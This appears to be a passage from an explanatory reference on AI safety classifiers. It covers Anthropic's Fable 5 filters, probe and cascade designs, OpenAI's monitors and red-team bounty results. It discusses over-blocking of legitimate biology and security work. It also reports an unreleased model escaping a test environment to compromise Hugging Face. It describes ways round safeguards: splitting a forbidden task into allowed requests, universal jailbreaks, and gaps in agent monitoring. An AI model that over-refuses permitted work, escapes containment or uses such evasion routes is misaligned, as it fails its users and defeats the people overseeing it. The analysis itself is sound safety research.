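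The claim that a false alarm is only a nuisance is weaker. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would frustrate people, but pointed out that a flagged user still gets an answer from another capable model. That is a fair description of the harm to someone who wants to know what a blood test means, but it fits a drug researcher less well. Anthropic's own example of why biology is hard to police is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The same example suggests that a false alarm can sometimes delay a medicine. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task after harmless requests.

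Even if both premises hold, blocking widely may not be the best response. A company could instead build a more precise classifier, check who its users are, or look for suspicious patterns afterward. Anthropic's answer is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This answer is good but limited. Biologists could not have used Fable 5 during a delay either, so the broad filter left them no worse off and everyone else better off. The argument gets weaker the longer the block lasts. It also works less well for people who defend computer systems, because attackers' tools keep improving while the defenders wait.

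Blocking widely can also move some of the risk to another model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the later Fable 5.1, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model with its fallbacks "measures slightly less aligned" than the same model alone. The fallback models sometimes answer requests that the stronger model would have refused.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

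Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's outputs). At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had any fallback, meaning a flagged request was passed to Claude Opus 4.8.

That figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. The per-message rate it implies depends on session length. If flags were independent, flags in 5% of sessions would mean flags on about 0.1% of messages in 50-message sessions, or about 1% in five-message sessions. The figure is also an average over very different users. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology, so a biology student could meet a fallback in nearly every session while an accountant never saw one.

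Anthropic calls its deliberate over-blocking a safety margin. It sets the classifier's threshold somewhat to the harmless side of the point where requests start to become dangerous. A harmful request then has to look much more innocent than it is to get past the classifier. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5's cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

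To show where the margin falls, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.
- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
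- Benign uses include debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs and responding to break-ins.

Fable 5's filter was meant to block everything in the first two categories. Because of its margin, it also catches a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and, less often, benign ones.

An operator can create a safety margin by lowering the threshold or by writing broader rules, and the two methods produce different mistakes. A low threshold makes the filter flag borderline cases. Under a broad rule, even a harmless question can get a high score and be blocked, because the classifier was trained to flag the whole subject. Fable 5's biology filter started with a very broad rule, so raising the threshold would probably have done little to help a schoolchild asking about cells.

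Anthropic instead spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The update, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5.

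If the new version missed nothing that the old one rightly caught, the 85% cut means that at least 85% of the old biology flags in those tests were on requests that Anthropic was later willing to allow. The remaining flags are harder to interpret because Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Professional virology is inside the scope, so a flag on a vaccine researcher's harmless work is correct by that definition. It is a false positive by the definition used in the rest of this reference, which covers any flag on harmless content.

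The cybersecurity filter changed in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The second figure counts both correct and mistaken interventions. It does not mean that 60% fewer sessions are interrupted, since a session that went from five interventions to two would still be interrupted.

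Part of the improvement came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filter often prevented, but not to write exploits for them. Users who want help finding vulnerabilities benefit whether the policy or the classifier improved. But not all of the 60% reflects greater accuracy, because allowing more content reduces flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

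The margin a filter needs also depends on whether users can see the filter. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had at first hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards because attackers can probe a visible one, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible.

### The price on a benchmark

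Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough estimate of how much Fable's stronger filter lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a gap of 5.1 percentage points, or about 8% of the Mythos score. The next model down, Claude Opus 5, scored 52.3%, so the filter removed more than half of the lead Fable would otherwise have had over it.

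The benchmark's 66 tasks cover computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics processor performance, according to paddo. None of these subjects is cybersecurity, yet Anthropic, in a footnote that paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". This suggests that the filter lowered the score by misjudging legitimate technical work.

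paddo gives a standard error of about two points for each model and concludes that the gap is real. That is a little too confident on the numbers alone. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, which makes the gap 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The footnote is better evidence, because Anthropic could see which tasks its safeguards had interrupted.

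The gap also gives a minimum for how often the filter intervened. Suppose it intervened on a share q of task attempts, on which Mythos would have succeeded at a rate m and the fallback succeeded at a rate b. Then

gap = q(m − b)

Since m − b cannot be more than 1, q must be at least 5.1%, unless chance accounts for some of the gap. But q could be much higher. If, to use invented figures, Mythos would have solved 60% of the interrupted tasks and the fallback solved 40%, the filter must have intervened on about a quarter of all attempts. A capable fallback can therefore hide many false alarms in an average score.

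A filter's effect on benchmark scores also depends on what happens after it flags a task. On most benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 finished the tasks that the cybersecurity filter had interrupted. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero whenever the safeguards intervened. The same classifier errors would therefore lower the score more on OSWorld 2.0 than on a test that allowed a fallback.

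Earlier results suggest that filters reduce performance more on some kinds of work than on others. In a table published by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Both scored 85.0 on OSWorld-Verified, and the table treats their results on several other tests as effectively equal. Users don't always realise that a filter is causing worse results. According to paddo, many users thought in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmark showed that its weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

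In November 2026 Anthropic replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The 85% reduction applies to Fable 5, and the 60% reductions and the 5.1-point gap apply to Fable 5.1. None of these figures measures Fable 5.2. The gap also reflects safeguards older than those Anthropic introduced in September, so it may overstate what later users lost.

### Complaints from security teams

People who defend computer systems have complained most forcefully about false alarms, since much of their work looks like an attack. They take malware apart, study working exploits and test whether a known weakness affects their own systems. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, and that an organisation under attack can't spare the time.

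Bianco's main example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the company's systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run without the provider's filters. The switch delayed its response, and Bianco points out that few organisations have the skills to make it during a crisis. His account doesn't establish whether a separate filter or the model's own training caused the refusal, which a developer would need to know to decide what to fix.

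./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) makes a more ordinary complaint. A software engineer asked Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This looks like a plain false positive, since Anthropic's published categories list fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. He also wants to adapt public exploit code to test whether it works against his services. Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk, so a more accurate classifier would still block him. To allow this, Anthropic would have to change its policy or find out who he is.

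Both writers argue that criminals avoid these problems. Attackers can choose downloadable models with few restrictions, or remove the safety training from a model that has it. How much this weakens the case for filters depends on how far the best commercial models are ahead of downloadable ones. Bianco believes that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a filter on Fable keeps little from attackers, but defenders also lose fairly little by moving to another model, apart from the trouble of setting it up. If the gap is still large, the filter keeps something valuable from attackers, but defenders lose much more too. The engineer's case is consistent with a small gap, since he used a downloadable model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the problem. Anthropic's fears about biological weapons are based on the assumption that the gap is still large.

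Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and keep an alternative ready. This is sensible advice because a provider's average refusal rate across all customers is a poor guide to the rate in an incident-response team.

### Verified access

Anthropic's main response is to relax the filters for people whose identity and work it has checked. The Cyber Verification Program offers models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program offers models with reduced biology safeguards for professional use. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, the life-sciences programme had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. The cybersecurity programme covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos-class models were to be added later. Mythos 5.1 was available only to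 certain US organisations, and Anthropic planned to admit others. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes and was inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2.

The reasoning is sound, because a classifier that reads only text lacks the information to decide. A bank's own security team and a thief can make the same request for a penetration test. As Anthropic puts it, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

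Verification also changes the base rate. In the first example, one exchange in 10,000 was harmful and 8.7% of flags were correct. Suppose that only one exchange in a million is harmful among verified users. With the same classifier and threshold, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. A filter that was wrong so often would be hard to justify, so it makes sense to give verified users a higher threshold or a narrower policy. This calculation depends on the verification checks working, and thieves have more reason to steal a verified account than an ordinary one.

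./techtipsy complains that applicants to the cybersecurity programme wait several business days for a decision, must hand over an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and may still be turned down. The delay matters most during a break-in, when a team that hasn't already applied gets no help from the programme. An organisation can apply in advance, but a small company may not know it needs to until a filter blocks its work.

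It is also unclear how much difference approval makes in practice. paddo cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be in the programme and still found Fable unusable for detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks). Another commenter reported that the programme lifts safeguards for whole organisations, not individual users. paddo treats both reports only as anecdotes, which seems right.

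The engineer also objects in principle to a private company, working with one government, deciding who may use the best tools to protect their own systems, and compares this to needing official permission to buy a kitchen knife. The comparison is weak for the most dangerous abilities, because many countries license access to explosives and certain pathogens, and few people object. It is stronger for routine security work, where a stranger could do little harm with the same answer. The early limits on Mythos 5.1 also blocked access outside the United States, so a hospital in Estonia could not get it, however good its reasons.

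Anthropic's second reply is to give defenders the model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a security alert or a patch for a vulnerability. Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review, works this way and runs on Mythos 5.1. It would suit the engineer who wanted a one-line fix, if his employer had a subscription that included it. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because its investigators needed to ask their own questions about an attack that had already happened.

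## Filters that read along as the model writes

Most chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter on the answer has to score an unfinished text and keep scoring it as it grows. This makes a threshold harder to apply than it would be to a finished text with one score.

### What waiting costs

Holding an answer back until a filter has read all of it makes every user wait. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds to appear. The operator also pays for all 1,000 tokens of an answer it may throw away. Waiting can do more damage with agents, because they take actions before they write their last message. If an agent deleted a file ten steps earlier, blocking that message doesn't restore the file.

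Scoring text early also has a drawback, because the filter can't take the ending into account. Suppose an answer opens with a murder threat and the next line gives the act and scene of the play it comes from. A streaming filter has to score the threat before the model has written that next line, while a filter that waits for the whole answer can use it.

A single flagged token can also be enough to stop an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on streaming filters, counts an answer as unsafe if the filter flags any part of it, as does a service that halts at the first flag. A harmless 1,000-token answer therefore gives the filter 1,000 chances to flag it wrongly. If the filter wrongly flagged one token in 100,000, it would stop about 1% of such answers, or fewer if the errors clustered as they do in sessions. Either way, a streaming filter's error rate per token must be much lower than the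 error rate per answer of a filter that gives one verdict on the whole answer.

Alibaba's Stream Qwen3Guard is a fairly simple example of the design. The service sends the user's prompt to the chatbot and the filter at the same time. One part of the filter labels the prompt, and another labels each token of the answer as it arrives, based on that token and all the tokens before it. The filter uses the same three labels as the ordinary version. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the surrounding software then determines whether to interrupt the conversation.

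A practical problem in training such a filter is identifying the token at which an answer turned bad. *NExT-Guard* describes both Stream Qwen3Guard and the monitor that Li and colleagues built as "token-supervised", meaning they were trained on labels for individual tokens. These labels take more work to produce than a single label for the whole text. Anthropic trained its newer filter, Constitutional Classifiers++, with one label per exchange.

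### The question beside the answer

Developers have to settle what a filter reads before they ask when it should decide. Suppose a book club's chatbot has a policy against giving away endings. A member asks who killed Lady Ashby in this month's novel, and the chatbot replies, "The gardener." A filter that reads only the reply, without the question, may miss that it gives away the ending.

An input-only classifier receives only the question, so it has to predict the model's reply. That reply might name the killer or tell the member to keep reading, but the classifier gives the same score either way because the question is the same. It will either block a harmless reply along with the spoiler or let both through.

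An output-only classifier reads only "The gardener", which would also be a good answer to someone asking who looks after the roses at the manor. Again the classifier has to treat the harmless case and the forbidden one alike. Running the two classifiers side by side doesn't solve this, because neither sees both the question and the answer.

An exchange classifier reads the question and the answer together, so it can flag the spoiler and pass the remark about the roses and the advice to keep reading. It can also do this as the model writes the answer. Its score should be low at the end of the question and jump when the word "gardener" appears.

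Anthropic's 2025 system, the first Constitutional Classifiers, used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks exploited this separation by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which scores the request alone, then the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it. It stores its earlier computations so that it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

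The change needed no special training. The researchers took their existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and had it read the answer as well. Paid attackers broke through it less than half as often per attempt as they had with the older pair of classifiers. But the filter needed 50% more computation, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers, which a smaller model had read before. The rest of the paper is therefore largely about how much computation the filter needs.

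### A score from the model's own activations

At each token t, a probe turns the list of activations aₜ into a raw score, and then uses σ to turn that score into a probability. The raw score is

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

A language model processes each token in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces its own activations. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one list. Probes that read fewer layers performed worse.

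Raw scores can jump about from one token to the next. A single alarming word might push the score up in the middle of a harmless sentence, and in a streaming service that one token would end the answer. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 raw scores:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that fifteen tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 8. (The scores here and in the examples below are invented.) Without averaging, the high-scoring token would get a probability of 0.9997, and any sensible threshold would flag it. Averaging all sixteen scores gives a raw score of −3.25 and a probability of about 0.04.

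The averaging also makes the probe slower to react. If harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones score 4, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token, so with a threshold of 0.5 the reader sees most of a sentence before the probe reacts. A service could hide the delay by showing its text 16 tokens behind the model, which at 50 tokens a second is about a third of a second. The researchers tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens, with worse results for much longer windows and for no window.

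In actual use the probe keeps a running average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and lets older ones fade:

mₜ = (1 − β)mₜ₋₁ + βzₜ

Here β is a fraction that sets how fast the old scores fade. The software has to store only one number between tokens, whereas the average over a window would require the last 16 scores.

### Learning from one label per exchange

The labels in Anthropic's training data apply to whole exchanges. An exchange counts as harmful if it contains any harmful content, and the data doesn't mark where that content begins.

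Go back to the book club and take two summaries of the novel. Both open with the same 100 tokens about the manor and the family. One then names the killer and the other stops at the second chapter. The first exchange has the label 1, for forbidden, and the second has the label 0. During training, the usual penalty for a predicted probability p is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. Each token of the shared opening appears once with each label, so its total penalty is

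−log p − log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so training would push the probe towards that score throughout a description of a country house, only because one of the two summaries ended badly.

That score is wrong because nothing in the opening shows how the answer will end. In a streaming service, a score near the threshold on a harmless opening may also stop every answer that begins that way, including the many that would have stayed harmless. The probe should score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the forbidden part arrives.

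Cunningham and colleagues got this behaviour by giving the tokens unequal weights in the penalty. If y is the label and ℓ is the usual penalty, the total for one exchange is

L = Σ vₜ · ℓ(y, σ(mₜ))

vₜ = e^(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(mₛ/τ)

The weights vₜ add up to 1. The constant τ controls how unequal they are, and the researchers set it to 1. A token with a high score gets a large weight, and a token that the probe scores as harmless gets almost none.

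Suppose the probe gives the 100 opening tokens an averaged score of −4 and the 20 tokens that reveal the killer a score of 4. With equal weights, the penalty for this exchange would be about 3.4, nearly all of it for scoring the opening as harmless. With the unequal weights, the opening carries less than 0.2% of the total weight and the penalty falls to about 0.02, so the probe can correctly score the opening as harmless with little penalty.

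The weights always add up to 1, so a probe can't avoid the penalty by giving every token a low score. If all 120 tokens of the forbidden summary score −4, they share the weight equally and the penalty is about 4.

For a harmless exchange, the same formula gives a large penalty for a single confident mistake. If 119 of 120 harmless tokens score −4 and one scores 4, equal weights would give an average penalty of about 0.05. The unequal weights put 96% of the total weight on that one token, which raises the penalty to about 3.9. This suits a streaming filter, because one flag cuts off everything that follows, however well the filter scored the other tokens.

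The researchers compared this method with two others. The first used the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. This also resembles streaming, but the probe learns from only one token at a time, and training can go badly. The second shifted gradually from ordinary scores to the highest score during training. The weighted penalty did better than both. On a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from attackers, averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

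On that set the probe nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. That would be a serious fault in a filter that can block requests. Anthropic uses the probe mainly to choose which exchanges to examine more closely.

### Where the money goes in a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, read all traffic, and sent roughly 10% of it to the second. The researchers could set the first classifier's threshold low because a false alarm there triggered a second check rather than a refusal.

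If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or about 77% of it. The cascade's total is 57% lower than it would be if the second stage ran on everything.

The measured reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but only part of it came from the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold without any first stage, because it used newer models and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated above, probably because the stages differed a little from the round figures.

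Further tuning could save the operator at most the remaining 23% of the bill, even if the first stage passed nothing on. To make the filter much cheaper, the researchers had to replace the first stage, and the probe was the obvious replacement.

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation. That comes to

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

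operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is some 21,000 times as many. With the probe in front, practically the whole cost of the filter is the cost of the exchanges that it escalates.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses another firm's model through a programming interface can't add its own. A probe's weights also fit only one model. OpenAI, which uses similar classifiers, trains and tunes them separately for each of its models because activation patterns differ between models.

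### The final score

In the finished system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Either check can outweigh the other, but only if its raw score is far enough from zero. Suppose the probe flags the exchange with a raw score of 2 (a probability of 0.88), while the text classifier rates it harmless with a score of −3 (0.05). The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 (0.44), so with a threshold of 0.5 the answer continues. If the classifier returned −1 instead, the combined score would be 0.65 (0.66), and the service would stop the answer.

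The final sum includes the probe's score, even though that score was already used to raise the alarm, because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the attackers' exchanges, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes, and combining them worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results. But an equal mixture of probe and classifier did almost as well, so the exact weights matter little.

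Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Users would therefore have noticed nothing in more than 99% of the escalated exchanges.

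The compute saving follows from the same figures. If the probe uses no extra compute and 5.5% of traffic goes to a text classifier that uses 1 unit, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This matches the measured saving. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the saving was about 40-fold. The next table sets the compute used by the old pair of classifiers at 100.

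| Filter | Relative cost | Queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about 14 more queries per 100,000 than the cascade of two text classifiers, but it cost much less to run and resisted attacks better. The systems guarded different Claude models, so such a small difference in refusals may not mean much.

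### Compared with the 2025 version

Anthropic reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is 3,800 extra refusals per million queries, compared with about 500 refusals of any kind under the new system. The new system adds about 1% to computation, which Anthropic calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, because the text classifier needs the same amount of computation whichever model it is used with.

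The probe and the cascade account for little of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic describes. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, with its separate classifiers, for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real queries. On those numbers, more than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% came before anyone added an exchange classifier, a cascade or a probe. The choice of threshold may explain part of that earlier fall, because the researchers set the rebuilt system's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The new architecture clearly reduced computation enough to run a stronger filter on everything.

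Anthropic's summary also gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but in the paper, it is the rate among all queries. Some refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate should be slightly below 0.05%. The figure is also for a filter whose policy covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most people never mention. Even at 0.05%, an agent that makes 500 calls would have about a 22% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were independent.

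### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also screens everything with a check that uses little compute and sends part of the traffic to one that uses more, but its first check detects topics. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first tier that determines whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. This tier uses several classifiers, including some that read activations, and a flag from any one of them sends the content to the second check.

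The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It classifies answers using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks those that fall under a high-risk entry. A student who asks how vaccines work would probably trigger the first tier, because the subject is biology, but pass the second.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that their own cascade differs in that its first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards, not for a topic. Recognising a topic is easier, and it leaves the hard judgement to the model best equipped to make it. The drawback is that the second tier's workload depends on how many people discuss the topic at all. Nearly every message from a university's biology department would go to the second tier, where a model that writes out its reasoning takes longer than a classifier that returns one number. Anthropic's probe can in principle clear most of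 those messages itself, but when it wrongly clears a dangerous one, no second check follows.

The second tier also applies a stricter policy than the one OpenAI trains into the main model. It blocks some dual-use help that the model might otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Verified researchers can get a more permissive setting, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories remain blocked.

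For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. When they detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmful, the answer ends there. Otherwise, the text resumes, so a false alarm causes a short delay but doesn't end the answer. The pause can't take back anything the user has already read, so it works best when the warning signs come before the harmful words. OpenAI first used this method with two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra.

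OpenAI's newer models still use filters of this kind. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, compares versions of that model with and without its separate biology classifiers.

GPT-6 Astra has another monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions as it works. It checks whether the agent is exceeding its user's instructions, for instance by moving private data or deleting things it wasn't asked to delete. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Some software sends each request to OpenAI separately, with no identifier linking it to earlier ones. The monitor can still raise an alert about such a request, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor's checks, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before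 the monitor intervenes.

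## How well filters stop dangerous instructions

The best evidence that text filters work comes from filters that block instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This material suits a filter for three reasons. The forbidden content is fairly narrow, so developers can cover it with training examples. Ordinary users rarely need it, so a strict threshold blocks few of them. A filter can also recognise steps for making a nerve agent from the text alone, whoever asks for them, whereas the same request for help getting into a locked email account could come from its owner or a thief.

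### Where the three conditions break down

A filter that guards only against known weapons can stay narrow because there are a limited number of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 distinguishes between helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon and replacing the rare experts who could develop a new one. Nobody can list weapons that don't exist yet, so a filter meant to prevent them has to cover research methods that medicine also uses. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 explained that it had long blocked "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries" but was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would want help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore passed most biology and chemistry queries to a weaker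 model.

Ordinary users do need most of biology. Two months later, Constantin reported an 85% cut in biology blocks, which suggests how much harmless traffic the broad rule had caught. Rewriting the rule can't solve the problem in computer security, where Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk work its filter blocks is part of professionals' daily jobs.

Harm is easiest to recognise when nobody disguises it, as in ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. In a long task, the harm may become visible only when the model is well into the work.

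Sometimes no single exchange contains the harm. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking it and never got a working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions, its testers obtained parts of the work through requests that Anthropic's policy allows. These requests left out the target and the overall goal. When a request did state the goal, the filter blocked it. Six sessions led nowhere. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the critical missing steps, and the testers ended up with an exploit. Even a perfect exchange classifier would have passed most of those requests, because its rules allowed them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make the finding less serious, but this is not a measured result.

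### Eight questions and a rubric

A filter's score on undisguised requests is weak evidence of how well it stops people who are trying to evade it. Developers therefore test safeguards by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to defeat them. The attacks vary, but they generally involve disguising a forbidden exchange as an allowed one.

The most worrying failure would be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues ran the first large trial of Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. Participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get past an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak.

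Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems in similar trials. Each participant had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward grew with the number of questions answered, and the maximum was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the trial.

The researchers graded each answer against one from a model without safeguards. For each question, language models listed the points that a harmful answer would contain, then counted how many of them the participant's answer included. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A strategy that passed on six or more of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability", called a serious failure below.

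This grading keeps vague or garbled answers from counting as successes, which matters because attacks that get round a filter often make the model's answers worse. In the researchers' tests, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. But the pass mark of half the points is arbitrary. Instructions that leave out one essential step may be useless to an amateur, while a trained chemist may need only that step. The rubric measures how detailed the instructions are, and nobody checks whether they would work in a laboratory.

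The next table gives the results. The last two columns are calculated from the counts, and the range covers the true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Filter | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
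| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

### How much the counts can show

The failure rate falls from 18.7 per million to 5.1, which looks like a large improvement, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the final system were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce on average

λ = 198,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

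serious failures. When rare failures happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

This gives a 2.5% chance of no failures and a 9.1% chance of one, so a filter no better than the old pair of classifiers would do at least as well as the final system about 12% of the time. The old pair's rate is also uncertain, since 13 is a small number, and allowing for that raises the 12% to about 15%.

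The same calculation gives 21% for the single exchange classifier and 5% for the cascade of text classifiers. Their failure rates are almost identical, but the evidence for the cascade is stronger because people attacked it two and a half times as often.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the newer designs were no better, there would be a 4% to 5% chance of a split this favourable to them. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs resist attack better than the old pair, but almost no evidence about which of the newer designs is best.

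These comparisons are imperfect because the trials used different models. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker has to get past the model's own trained refusals as well as the filter, so a more cautious model would make its filter look more effective. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers account for most of a system's resistance.

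The researchers also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with rubrics, which probably made their attacks more effective. They removed the credit that had limited participants' attempts, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so lowered the failure rate per attempt. They cut the rewards for strategies that worked on fewer questions, so some participants may not have bothered to submit one that worked on only six. It is hard to say which way these changes moved the results overall.

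The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system means only that no strategy passed on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and the strategy behind the single serious failure worked on at least six. By that definition it looks like a universal jailbreak, though less complete than the four strategies that got answers to all eight questions against the old pair.

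Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers past the cascade of text classifiers either. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. When nobody succeeds in a bounty programme, the result shows only what the participants could do with their tools and time. The same experts might also break the final system.

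### The Fable 5 tests of June 2026

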